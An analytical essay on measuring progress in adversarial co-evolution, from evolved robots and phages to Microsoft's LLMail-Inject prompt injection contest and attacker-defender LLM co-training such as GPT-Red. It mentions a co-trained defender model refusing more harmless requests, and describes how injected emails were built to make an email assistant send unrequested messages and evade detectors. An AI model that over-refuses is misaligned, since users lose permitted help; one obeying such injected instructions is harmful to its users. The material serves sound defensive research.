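Cliff and Miller, who evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed a remedy in 1995. After a run, the researcher tests the best individual of each generation against the best opponent of that generation and of every earlier one. The results go into a grid of shaded squares, which Cliff and Miller called a CIAO plot, for Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponents. Steady progress produces smooth shading, because individuals beat older opponents by wider margins, while regular cycling produces diagonal bands. The invented table has these bands, since every row, reading right from the diagonal, follows the sequence 60, 20, 40, 60 as far as the row extends.

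Real plots are harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock counted 22 in the literature, of which eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern; none had regular bands. Their rock–paper–scissors experiments suggest that either irregular cycling or random drift can produce a tartan pattern, so they advise researchers to examine the strategies as well as the plots.

Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament adds future opponents by testing the best robot of each generation against the best opponent of every generation. A robot cannot have adapted to opponents that did not yet exist, so doing well against them is some evidence of global progress. In each of the ten runs of Nolfi and Floreano's first experiment, two populations of 100 robots evolved for 100 generations. On average, the tournament scores did not rise over the generations.

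They then tried to stop the robots from losing good strategies. Rosin and Belew had suggested keeping the best individual of every generation in an archive, the Hall of Fame, and testing new individuals against it. With ten opponents drawn at random from all earlier generations, the tournament scores rose steadily and came close to the maximum. But when Nolfi and Floreano matched these robots against robots from the ordinary runs, the advantage was smaller than the tournament scores had suggested. They repeated the comparison with prey that also had cameras. The archive again produced better tournament scores, yet this time the ordinary robots tended to win the direct matches. (Results varied a lot between runs, and one of the four comparisons went the other way.)

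The likely reason is that the tournament took its opponents from the archive the robots had trained on. A language model defender trained on every past attack, whether written by people or by another model, would also score misleadingly well when tested on those attacks.

### Opponents from separate runs

Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, compare this to confusing the training set with the test set. To avoid it, they tested individuals against opponents from other runs, which serve as a validation set because the individuals never evolved against them. The creatures were simulated bodies made of hinged blocks, and they competed in pairs to end up closer to a cube. Each run lasted 500 generations. They sampled every tenth champion, which cut the number of matches to about 1 per cent of a full master tournament.

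One of the sampled champions could beat every opponent the other population produced, before or after it. But selection replaced it with a creature that did better against the other population's champion at the time, and that creature's descendants then lost to the next type of opponent.

Miconi and Channon then took the four populations from two runs and tested each champion against the 150 champions of the other three. Some champions that had beaten every opponent in their own run beat nearly all 150, while others with the same record did much worse. One population had several of these undefeated champions and a population from the other run had none, yet almost all of the first population's champions did far worse in the wider test than the second's. Presumably the first population had faced weak opponents in its own run. A defence that beats every attacker in one competition could likewise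 have faced only weak attackers.

Researchers can also write the outside opponents by hand. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes how Noble and Watson evolved poker players and measured them against a few fixed strategies they had written themselves. These strategies were not especially good, and once the evolved players beat them easily, the scores can't show much further improvement. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, replace their reference individual from time to time as the players improve. That keeps the test hard, but scores from before and after a replacement are not directly comparable.

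### 150,000 generations of predators and prey

Simione and Nolfi (2019) report in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* that earlier experiments with competing robots had shown no long-term global progress. They thought opportunistic changes, which help against current opponents but hurt against others, caused this, and designed an algorithm to filter them out.

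Their robots were simulated discs 17 centimetres across, in a square arena with three-metre sides. A small neural network steered each robot. The prey could move slightly faster than the predators. A trial lasted up to 100 seconds. The sooner a predator touched the prey, the higher it scored, and the prey's score was one minus the predator's.

Simione and Nolfi compared three algorithms, with 80 predators and 80 prey in each. In the Vanilla algorithm, all robots evolved against all 80 current opponents. In the Standard algorithm, ten robots evolved for 100 generations against ten opponents chosen to be strong and different from one another. The algorithm then tested those ten robots and the original 80 against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80. A robot that improved against its ten training opponents but got worse against the other 70 would tend to drop out. The Simplified algorithm used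 the same filter, but picked the ten opponents by average score alone, with no extra weight for doing well against strong opponents.

Simione and Nolfi ran each algorithm five times for 150,000 generations, then held a master tournament with robots from every 10,000th generation. To measure historical progress, they looked for the most recent past opponents against which robots did significantly better than against current ones. To measure global progress, they tested each generation against the opponents of generation 150,000 and looked for the most recent ancestors that it significantly outperformed. The table gives the last generation at which the robots were still improving by each measure.

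| | Standard | Simplified | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical progress, predators | 130,000 | 140,000 | none |
| Historical progress, prey | 140,000 | 140,000 | none |
| Global progress, predators | 80,000 | 90,000 | none |
| Global progress, prey | 120,000 | 110,000 | none |

Under the Standard algorithm, the predators improved over the run but their score against current prey fell, so same-generation scores alone would have made them appear to be getting worse. By generation 150,000 they scored about 0.25 against current prey, but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The prey scored about 0.75 against current predators and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000.

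Simione and Nolfi also define a rate of progress as the gain in performance against earlier opponents divided by the number of generations it took. They report no figures for it, only that the Standard algorithm progressed faster than the Simplified one.

They describe the outcome as global progress over more than 100,000 generations. By their own measure, this holds for the prey but not for the predators. Predators from generation 140,000 significantly outperformed only those from generation 30,000 or earlier. But with just five runs, the statistical tests could detect only fairly large differences, so smaller gains may have continued for longer.

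The generation-150,000 opponents also came from the same runs as the robots they tested. A comparison across algorithms partly addresses this. Standard predators scored higher against Simplified and Vanilla prey than against Standard prey, and the same was true with the roles reversed. This could still be because Standard prey had evolved against Standard predators.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a follow-up from Nolfi's laboratory, reports a fairer test, comparing a revised version of the Standard algorithm with three that use archives of past opponents. Each algorithm ran ten times, and all 40 champion predators met all 40 champion prey. The revised algorithm's predators averaged 0.57, against 0.28 to 0.42 for the others, and its prey averaged 0.72, against 0.51 to 0.61. The archive algorithms also made progress overall, but with setbacks. Filtering out opportunistic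 changes therefore seems to help, at least for robots chasing each other in a small arena.

### Bacteria and viruses from the freezer

Biologists can run much the same test on bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. Many microbes survive freezing and thawing, so a laboratory can store samples of both sides as they evolve together. In a time-shift experiment, researchers then expose bacteria from one point in time to phages from earlier, contemporary and later points. They compare across time because infection rates between contemporaries may hardly change when both sides keep adapting, as *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains.

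The review *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes an experiment in which researchers froze samples of bacteria and phages at intervals as they co-evolved in the laboratory. The bacteria were most resistant to ancestral phages and least resistant to phages from 15 bacterial generations in the future, so both sides had changed quickly. *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race* applies the method to *Streptococcus thermophilus*, testing all nine pairings of bacteria and phages from days 1, 4 and 9, which makes it a small master tournament.

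According to *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum*, a steady rise in resistance or infectivity from past to present to future points to an arms race, while peaks and dips point to fluctuating dynamics. In the invented contest, attacks from rounds one to four succeed against the round-three defence 40, 20, 60 and 40 per cent of the time, which fits the pattern of peaks and dips.

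### Old opponents cannot adapt

Unlike a recorded attack text, a saved robot can react to a new opponent during a trial, but neither can revise its strategy when replayed. The last predators' score of 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 therefore probably overstates their ability, since the old prey had no chance to evolve against them.

Opponents from the future or from separate runs make the sample more varied, but they did not develop against the particular robot under test either. A robot can do well against a varied sample and still have a weakness that a single opponent exposes. In the 2025 follow-up, one champion predator was effective against most prey, but one prey moved back and forth in a way that made the predator spin harmlessly on the spot. With 40 prey in the test, losing completely to one lowers the average score by at most 0.025, but an adaptive attacker who found that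 movement would use it every time.

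## Microsoft's email challenge and its rebuilt defences

Researchers who evolve robots can save every generation and replay any pairing they like. Organisers of AI contests rarely do this, but Microsoft came fairly close with LLMail-Inject, a prompt injection contest that it ran with researchers from ETH Zurich and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. The first of the contest's two rounds, which Microsoft called phases, ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and the second began in March 2025. All entrants were attackers. Microsoft built the defences and rebuilt them between the phases. The contest's paper, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), reports how old and new versions of the same detector performed against attacks from both phases, filling all four cells of the two-by-two table for that detector.

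### What an attack had to get past

The target was a simulated email assistant built on a language model. An imaginary user asked it to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them. The assistant retrieved the relevant emails from a small database, read them, and could send emails on the user's behalf. An attacker could add one email to the database, writing both its subject and body, to try to make the assistant send an email the user had not asked for. Each submission, one email aimed at one version of the assistant, counts here as one attempt.

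A submission had to clear five stages: the assistant had to retrieve the email, the defence had to fail to detect it, and the assistant had to call its email-sending tool, use the right address and include the right content. After every submission, Microsoft told the attacker the result of each stage. This contest had much less trouble with judging errors than Amazon's because success depended on whether an email with the right address and content was sent.

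Phase 1 had four scenarios. In the first two, the user asks for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, so the assistant always reads the attacker's. In the third, the user asks about a topic, and the attacker's email also has to be relevant enough for the assistant to retrieve it. The fourth is similar, but the attacker has to extract sensitive data from the inbox. Each scenario came with two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini to prioritise some sources of instructions over others.

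Each model in each scenario came with five defence configurations, which Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) describes:

- Spotlighting marks the emails as data, for example with special delimiters or by encoding them, so that the model can tell them apart from instructions.
- Prompt Shields is a text classifier, trained to recognise prompt injections.
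- An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the input and decides whether it contains an attack.
- TaskTracker looks inside the model. It records the model's internal activations after the user's request and again after the model has read the emails, and a simple classifier looks for signs in the difference that the model has drifted from its task.
- The fifth configuration stacks all of these, and a single email has to get past every one.

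Four scenarios, two models and five configurations make 40 combinations, or sub-levels. Attackers could work on them in any order.

Microsoft told the attackers which defences they faced and listed published work on the methods. It withheld the assistant's replies and the name of the email-sending tool, and filtered that name out of incoming emails. The Phase 1 winner, who worked alone and solved 36 sub-levels, pointed out that a real attacker would first test on their own account, where the replies are visible. The contestants were therefore adaptive attackers, but they had less feedback than some real attackers would have.

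Each team could submit at most once a minute. Microsoft also fixed the random seed of both models, so resending an email should have produced the same result, and a team had to write something different to get another chance. The number of submissions is therefore a better measure of effort here than in tests where an attacker can repeat one prompt until it succeeds by chance.

### The rebuild

Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) also announced Phase 2 and listed what had changed in the defences:

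- Microsoft upgraded the text classifier to the latest version of Prompt Shields.
- It updated the prompt that tells the LLM judge what to do.
- It moved TaskTracker to newer language models.
- It added a blocklist, built from earlier submissions and meant to stop the ones that had succeeded in Phase 1, along with paraphrases of them.
- It added input sanitisation, which cleans the incoming text.
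- It changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the user's query, to encourage the model not to follow instructions found in emails.

No Phase 1 defence carried over unchanged. The new user query is unusual on this list because it changes the test as much as the defence. A company can write its own system prompt, but it can't rely on users to word their requests in a way that discourages prompt injection.

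The contest around the defences changed too.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Teams | 292 | 110 additional |
| Scenarios | 4 | 2, both reused |
| Sub-levels | 40 | 24 |
| Submissions per sub-level | 9,268 | 3,788 |
| Prize money | $10,000 | $6,000 |

(The submissions per sub-level are simple averages. Each scenario had 12 sub-levels in Phase 2 instead of 10, presumably because the blocklist became a sixth configuration for each model.)

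The average sub-level in Phase 2 thus got about 40 per cent as many attempts as in Phase 1, from a somewhat different group competing for less money. Some Phase 2 attackers may have been more skilled, since anyone who returned had weeks of practice. The number of teams in Phase 1 is also uncertain, as Microsoft counted 224 and the paper reports 292.

### Where the attacks failed

Hashmi, Patel and Yin used the published submissions to build their own detector, and counted how many of them had cleared each stage. The table uses their counts, from *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026).

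| Share of submissions in which | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the assistant retrieved the email | 97.74% | 99.88% |
| the defence missed it | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| the assistant called the tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| the attack fully succeeded | 0.814% | 0.337% |

The shares in the last row correspond to about 3,000 successful attacks in Phase 1 and 300 in Phase 2. The attack success rate fell by 59 per cent.

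Very little of the fall occurred at the detection stage, where the share of emails that got through dropped by only two percentage points. But that share is hard to interpret, because eight of the 40 sub-levels in Phase 1 used only spotlighting, which detects nothing, and the contest's software recorded every submission there as undetected. The share therefore depends on both how good the detectors were and how much time attackers spent on those eight sub-levels.

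The larger drop is in tool calls. The assistant processed emails even when a detector had flagged them, and a tool call in that case still counted as a failure. The shares that Hashmi and colleagues publish for both phases together imply that about five in six tool calls came from flagged emails. The tool-call row therefore mostly measures how readily the model obeyed an email, whether or not a detector had flagged it. A system prompt that discourages obedience could well have lowered the figure, but so could the loss of two scenarios or a larger share of submissions aimed at the more resistant of the two models.

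### Counting teams instead of submissions

Another defect of the raw rate is that it depends on how much attackers probe. Attackers learned about a defence by sending it emails and looking at which stages failed, so many submissions were probes. In an invented example, two teams attack the same sub-level. One succeeds on its 10th submission and the other on its 990th, for a raw success rate of 2 in 1,000, or 0.2 per cent. If the second team had given up after 10 submissions, the raw rate would have been 1 in 20, or 5 per cent, and the same defence would have looked 25 times weaker.

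Microsoft's scoring made this worse. A sub-level was worth 40,000 points to the first team that solved it and a little less to each later team, down to a floor of 30,000. Every solver's points then shrank by 15 per cent for each team that had solved the sub-level. A team that was the only one to solve a sub-level got 34,000 points. If ten teams solved it, the first got about 7,900 and the tenth about 5,900. This drew good attackers to the hardest sub-levels, where they often failed. They earned nothing for a second success on the same sub-level.

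*LLMail-Inject* therefore uses a team success rate, which counts teams instead of submissions. A team that broke a defence counts once, however many emails it took, so one very busy team cannot dominate the result. This suits defenders, who probably want to know how many of the people who try will eventually get in.

The team success rate still depends on attacker effort. A team that leaves after three emails without succeeding counts as a failure, just like a team that sends 3,000 without succeeding. The average sub-level attracted far fewer submissions in Phase 2, which alone could have lowered the rate. The rate is also uncertain because the number of teams is uncertain.

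The paper gives a second measure that does take effort into account, the average number of submissions a team made before its first success. It was about 89 against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the LLM judge. At one submission a minute, these come to at least an hour and a half, two hours and 40 minutes, and almost eight and a half hours. By this measure, the judge was by far the hardest of the three to beat. But the average leaves out teams that never succeeded, so it probably understates the work needed to beat each defence, and by more for the defences that fewer teams beat. Attackers also chose the order of the sub-levels, so a team that tried the judge last would have had more experience by then than a team that started with it.

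### The same classifier, old and new

Neither measure shows whether results changed because the defences improved or because the attackers were different. The replay does, for one detector at a time. *LLMail-Inject* ran the old and new versions of the text classifier on attacks from both phases and reports the share each version caught, so here a higher number is better for the defender.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
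|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 attacks | 60.4% | 67.8% |
| Phase 2 attacks | 42.5% | 48.7% |

The full table shows that the new classifier caught more of the attacks than the old one in both sets, and that the Phase 2 attacks were harder for either version to catch. A same-round comparison hides the improvement because it includes only the old classifier on Phase 1 attacks and the new one on Phase 2 attacks. The detection rate then falls from 60.4 to 48.7 per cent, as if the upgrade had made the classifier worse.

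Amazon's results raised the worry that weaker attackers might make a defence look better than it was, but in Microsoft's challenge a change in the attacks made a better classifier look worse. The same results could also be read as showing that the defences improved, because the attackers' rate of full successes fell by more than half.

The identity set out earlier for two rounds gives two ways to split the 11.7-point fall into a part due to the classifier and a part due to the attacks.

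| | Due to the new classifier | Due to the new attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing classifiers on Phase 2 attacks | +6.2 | −17.9 | −11.7 |
| Comparing classifiers on Phase 1 attacks | +7.4 | −19.1 | −11.7 |

In the first row, the attacks change while the old classifier is still in place (60.4 to 42.5), and then the classifier changes (42.5 to 48.7). In the second row, the classifier changes first (60.4 to 67.8), and then the attacks change (67.8 to 48.7). The order matters because the upgrade added 1.2 points more against the old attacks than against the new ones. This difference depends on both the classifier and the attacks, but the first row counts it as part of the classifier's effect and the second as part of the attacks' effect. Averaging the two rows gives +6.8 for the classifier and −18.5 for the attacks, but these averages don't correspond to any sequence of changes that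 could have happened.

The upgrade gained 6.2 points against the attackers who came next, slightly less than the 7.4 points it would have gained against the attacks Microsoft already had. The difference is larger as a share of the attacks that the old classifier missed. The new version caught 19 per cent of those in the Phase 1 set but only 11 per cent in the Phase 2 set. A defender who tested the upgrade only on old attacks would have somewhat overestimated how well it would work on new ones.

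### How far to trust the replay

All of these attacks were replayed from recordings, which usually biases the results, so 7.4 points is probably too high and 6.2 too low. The 6.2 is more convincing because the new classifier did better even on the set where replay was biased against it.

The choice of attacks also affects the result. The replay used a selection of the submissions, and almost any method of selection introduces some bias. Including every submission would fill the sets with half-finished probes. Including only emails that had beaten a given classifier would give that classifier a detection rate near zero on its own phase. The published rates rule this out, since each version caught around half or more of the attacks from its own phase. The sets can still include some emails that attackers kept because they evaded the classifier then in use, and others aimed at different defences.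 Teams that submitted thousands of variants may also carry more weight than teams that submitted a few. A change in any of these proportions between phases would shift the −17.9 and −19.1 figures even if no attacker had become more skilled.

The detection threshold also matters. This kind of detector scores each email and flags it if the score is high enough, and the replay used thresholds of 0.99. A score of 0.99 may be easier to reach with the new classifier than with the old one. If the new classifier gives higher scores to everything, it will catch more attacks but also flag more harmless emails.

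Hashmi and colleagues showed how large that problem can be with a simple detector trained on the LLMail-Inject attacks and another collection of injections. It flagged 65.2 per cent of a set of harmless texts chosen because they contain words typical of attacks. When they added harmless texts of this kind to the training data, the false alarms fell to 0.6 per cent, and accuracy on the other collection fell slightly. Their detector is far cruder than Prompt Shields, so the 65.2 per cent can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate of Microsoft's product. But the result shows that a gain of six or seven points in detection is hard to judge without knowing the false alarm rate.

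### Harder for which defence?

*LLMail-Inject* concludes that the attacks "became harder" in Phase 2. This is true for both versions of the text classifier, which caught a share of attacks 18 or 19 points lower than in Phase 1, but false for TaskTracker, which caught a larger share in Phase 2.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that the text classifier examines the email itself, while TaskTracker examines the email's effect on the model. A Phase 2 attacker had to avoid anything resembling a successful Phase 1 attack and also manipulate a model that Microsoft had told more firmly to ignore emails. An email that read more innocently but pushed the model further off its task could do both, and it would be harder for the text classifier to catch and easier for TaskTracker. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a change in which defences the attackers targeted could produce the same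 pattern.

Either way, the ranking of attacks by difficulty depends on the defence. If Microsoft had replayed only TaskTracker, it might have concluded that the attackers had got worse. The second column of the split, "due to the new attacks", therefore applies to one classifier and doesn't measure how much the attackers improved in general.

The blocklist makes that column even harder to interpret, because the defenders partly caused the change in the attacks. Microsoft built the list from attacks that had worked, so attackers facing it had to write emails unlike those. The new emails would presumably have moved away from the ones the old text classifier was trained on even if the attackers' skill had stayed the same.

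The resistance a blocklist like this provides is almost entirely specific. It would block nearly all the successful Phase 1 attacks if they were replayed, because it is made from them. Including paraphrases widens its coverage somewhat, but by design it does not cover new ideas for attacks. It is still worth having, because real attackers copy what has worked for others, and inventing a new attack takes them longer. Measuring how much longer requires new attacks, so Phase 2 is a much better test of this than any replay of Phase 1.

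Hashmi and colleagues trained a simple text model on Phase 1 submissions to predict which emails would get past the defences, then tested it unchanged on Phase 2. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen email that got through above one that did not, so guessing would score 50 per cent. When training and test submissions were drawn at random from the same pool, a model for this task scored about 91 per cent. The model trained on Phase 1 scored 45.5 per cent on the emails that the assistant retrieved in Phase 2, slightly worse than guessing. What helped an email get through in Phase 1 did not help in Phase 2 and may have slightly reduced its chances, possibly because of the blocklist.

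That is what one would expect if the defenders had gone through the successful attacks and blocked them. But the emails and the mix of sub-levels had changed as well as the defences, so the experiment doesn't show which side was responsible. It does show that the results of one phase were little help in predicting those of the next.

### Phase 2 against the full stack

The paper states that the two phases are not a controlled comparison. This is clearly true of the contest as a whole, because the defences, the user's query, the scenarios, the entrants and the prizes all changed at once. It is less true of the replay, which gives both versions of the classifier the same emails. But the replay measures only detection. To succeed, an email that a classifier misses must still make the model act, and most of the emails that got past the defences did not.

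No Phase 2 attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with every defence stacked. The text classifier can't explain this by itself, because even the new version missed 51.3 per cent of the replayed Phase 2 attacks. The other detectors must have caught much of what it missed, or the model must have declined to act on it, or both. Stacking helps most when the layers fail on different emails, and the opposite trends for the text classifier and TaskTracker suggest that those two do. The lack of any success is stronger evidence for the defence if attackers made many serious attempts. The scoring gave them a good reason to try, since a team that solved such a sub-level alone would have earned more points than from several of the easy ones.

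## Attacker and defender models trained against each other

The emails that Microsoft replayed could not respond to the new classifier, but a saved copy of a language model attacker can write new attacks and, if it can query the defender, revise them. Several research groups now train attacker and defender models against each other, which is called co-training. They reward the attacker when an attack succeeds, train the defender to refuse attacks that worked, and repeat. As with evolved robots, they can save both sides at any point and test any saved attacker against any saved defender. They can also rerun the process with one side frozen to find out what caused a change.

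In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) co-trained a 7-billion-parameter defender with attackers of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The attackers were first trained against a fixed model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Attacker and defender then alternated, with ten training steps per turn. Half of the requests in the defender's training were harmless, so it could not do well by refusing everything. The table gives attack success rates on four public sets of harmful prompts.

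| Test set | Before co-training | After, with the 7B attacker | After, with the 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |

The prompts stayed the same, so these falls come from changes to the defender. Some of the improvement may come from over-refusal. After training with the larger attacker, the defender answered 88.8 per cent of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in one set, down from 99.2 per cent.

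The attack success rate fell least on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks from the internet. With the larger attacker, it fell by 39 per cent on DAN, compared with 75 to 93 per cent on the other three sets. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attackers kept using a few ways of framing a request, so the defender was never trained against anything like DAN. Another co-training method, AdvGame, reduced the success rate on DAN to 10.3 per cent with the same starting model, so the weakness is not inherent in co-training.

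In runs without the attacker's practice stage, the defender dominated early on, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. But it ended up more vulnerable on all four test sets, averaging 32.1 per cent on WildJailbreak instead of 21.8, though the three runs of each version varied a lot. Judged only by the success rate during training, this defender could have looked like the stronger one.

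### Two attacker updates, then one defender update

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the loss of variety in attackers trained against GPT-4.1, which never changed. Two studies from November 2026 measured it during co-training. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini as the defender. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, which stayed fixed for the run. The current defender answered all 1,536, and a classifier marked each one as a success (1) or a failure (0). Training then used the advantage of each attack over the others for the same behaviour:

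$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r is the mark, r̄ the average mark of the 16 attacks and σ their standard deviation. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the attacker more likely to write text like the successes and less likely to write text like the failures. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that behaviour.

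Each run had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, with one defender update after every two attacker updates. The defender learned from at most 64 pairs to prefer a short refusal to a harmful answer it had given, and from up to 32 further pairs to keep answering harmless requests.

Tava measured the attacker separately by having it write eight attacks for each of 26 other behaviours after every update, and scoring them against the untrained defender. Because that defender stays fixed, a rise in the attacks' success rate means that the attacker has improved, at least as measured by the classifier.

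The same attacks supply the measure of variety, attack diversity retention (ADR). It uses a sentence encoder and the same cosine distance as the analysis of Amazon's conversations. Write d_b(u) for the average distance between attacks on behaviour b after u updates. Then

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacks on a given behaviour are as varied as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that variety.

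| After 24 attacker updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First attacks that succeeded against the untrained defender | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| The same before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The attackers became far more successful but lost nearly 40 per cent of their variety. Part of this loss arises because the attacks grew longer and the encoder tends to place long texts closer together. Comparing attacks of similar length gives an ADR of 0.68 to 0.72. Tava chose when to stop after seeing that diversity had fallen in all three runs, so the final figures may look somewhat more conclusive than they are.

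### Freezing the defender

The defender's training is a plausible cause of the drop in attacker diversity. As the defender learns to refuse attacks that used to work, fewer kinds of attack remain for the attacker to use. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this with three versions of the experiment. One repeated the co-training, one left the defender untrained throughout, and one had the attacker learn at half the usual rate. All three used the same random seed, behaviours and starting models.

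| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success against the untrained defender after 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success against the untrained defender after 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The attacker facing a frozen defender lost half its variety in 12 updates. The co-trained attacker had lost only a tenth by then, but after 24 updates it had lost nearly as much as the other. Attackers can therefore lose variety even when the defender doesn't adapt, and in this experiment adaptation seems to have delayed the loss.

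Tava traces the narrowing to the reward. From the first update on, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall. Over the first 12 updates, an attack whose closest predecessor had succeeded was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than one whose closest predecessor had failed. This was true in all three arms, including the one with a frozen defender. An attacker that isn't rewarded for variety will presumably keep moving towards attacks that already work. By the end, 80 to 92 per cent of the training attacks in the frozen arm began with the same four words. The explanation fits the records, but nobody has yet changed the reward to see whether the narrowing stops.

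A measure based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed in any arm. Amazon's diversity score for its human teams also compared wording and might have missed a change like this one.

Each arm had only one run, which is enough to show that an attacker can narrow against a defender that never changes, but not that freezing the defender speeds this up. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 at that point. The frozen arm also happened to start with two exceptionally large updates, which may have given it a head start. The four co-trained runs, including those from the earlier study, had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.89 after 12 updates. Their average is 0.27 above the frozen arm, whereas the co-trained run in the table is 0.40 above it.

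### Success against the current and the untrained defender

Defender adaptation would be the difference in success rate between the same attacks run against the untrained defender and against the current one. Tava's studies report something close to this comparison. In the earlier study, attacks on the current defender succeeded 33.5, 17.3 and 25.2 per cent of the time over the three full runs. The combined rate rose from 4 per cent over the first three updates of each run to 41 per cent over the last three. At the end, 58 to 85 per cent of first attacks succeeded against the untrained defender.

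The defender's training may not explain the whole gap between the two rates, because the rates come from different behaviours and the attacker has had one more update by the time it writes the test attacks. The frozen arm shows how much these differences can matter, since its defender never changed and any gap there must have another cause.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
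|---|---|---|---|
| Success in training, updates 7–12 | 16–34% | 19–41% | – |
| Success against the untrained defender after 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success in training, updates 21–24 | 57–65% | 51–67% | 25–35% |
| Success against the untrained defender after 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

After 12 updates, the gap was at least 20 points with a frozen defender and at least 16 with co-training, so there was no sign of defender adaptation at that point. By the end, it was 19 to 27 points with co-training and 18 to 28 at half the learning rate, compared with 0 to 16 with a frozen defender. This is what we would expect if the defender's training had begun to help, but the evidence is weak because each arm had only one run. Also running the saved test attacks against the current defender would give a much clearer answer.

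The defender also received little training. Each of its updates took about 12 optimisation steps, while an attacker update could take 64, and the attacker was updated twice for every defender update. A more thoroughly trained defender might have kept up with the attacker or changed how the narrowing proceeded.

All these success rates depend on a single classifier, which also supplied the attacker's reward. If the classifier mistakes some harmless answers for harmful ones, the attacker can learn to elicit those answers, and its measured success will rise against every defender. Tava did not have people check the labels.

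### A shrinking repertoire

Attack success rose in all of these runs, but the narrowing suggests that it could later fall without much gain in robustness. In an invented example, attackers start with five methods, use them equally often, and succeed 40 per cent of the time with each. Rewarded only for success, they gradually come to use just one method. The defender then learns to refuse that method completely. The success rate drops to zero, although the other four methods would still succeed 40 per cent of the time. Replaying the original mix of attacks against this defender would give a success rate of 32 per cent.

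Replaying old attacks usually makes a new defence look stronger than it is, but here it is the harder test because the old attacks are more varied than the new ones. Researchers who evolve robots keep archives of past opponents for a similar reason. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the version of their defender from the point where the attacker's reward levelled off, since further training might only have fitted the defender to the attacker's few remaining strategies.

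### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used co-training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that specialises in prompt injection. The model started from GPT-5.5 and trained with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. The attacker can usually alter one tool result or a few files that the defender will read, and it can query the defender and revise its attack before submitting it. It earns a reward if the final attack is valid and succeeds, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

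In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues froze the attacker in some runs, the reverse of Tava's control. They compared defenders trained against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could query the defender, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defender that trained alongside its attacker was the most robust to direct prompt injections held out from training. The researchers also tested attackers from successive stages of training against defenders from successive stages, much like the master tournament for robots. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender, so there was little sign of cycling.

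Their account of variety agrees with Tava's. Attackers trained against defenders that did not learn succeeded mainly against those defenders and were more likely to settle on a few strategies, although the paper gives no figures for this. Training alongside a single defender often had the same result. Having many different defenders helped. In one run an attacker faced nine frozen models, and attacks that beat one of them often failed on others. Variety among opponents may therefore matter more than whether they adapt.

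### What GPT-Red measured in GPT-5.6

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red finished training before it generated attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. It could therefore serve as a fixed reference across models, though it still revises its attacks for each one. In a replica of a public contest on indirect prompt injection, its success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives its success rates against Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, as 3.77 per cent for indirect injections and about 0.05 per cent for direct ones.

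The comparison favours GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against GPT-5.5 and earlier models. A fairer test would first let GPT-Red train against GPT-5.6.

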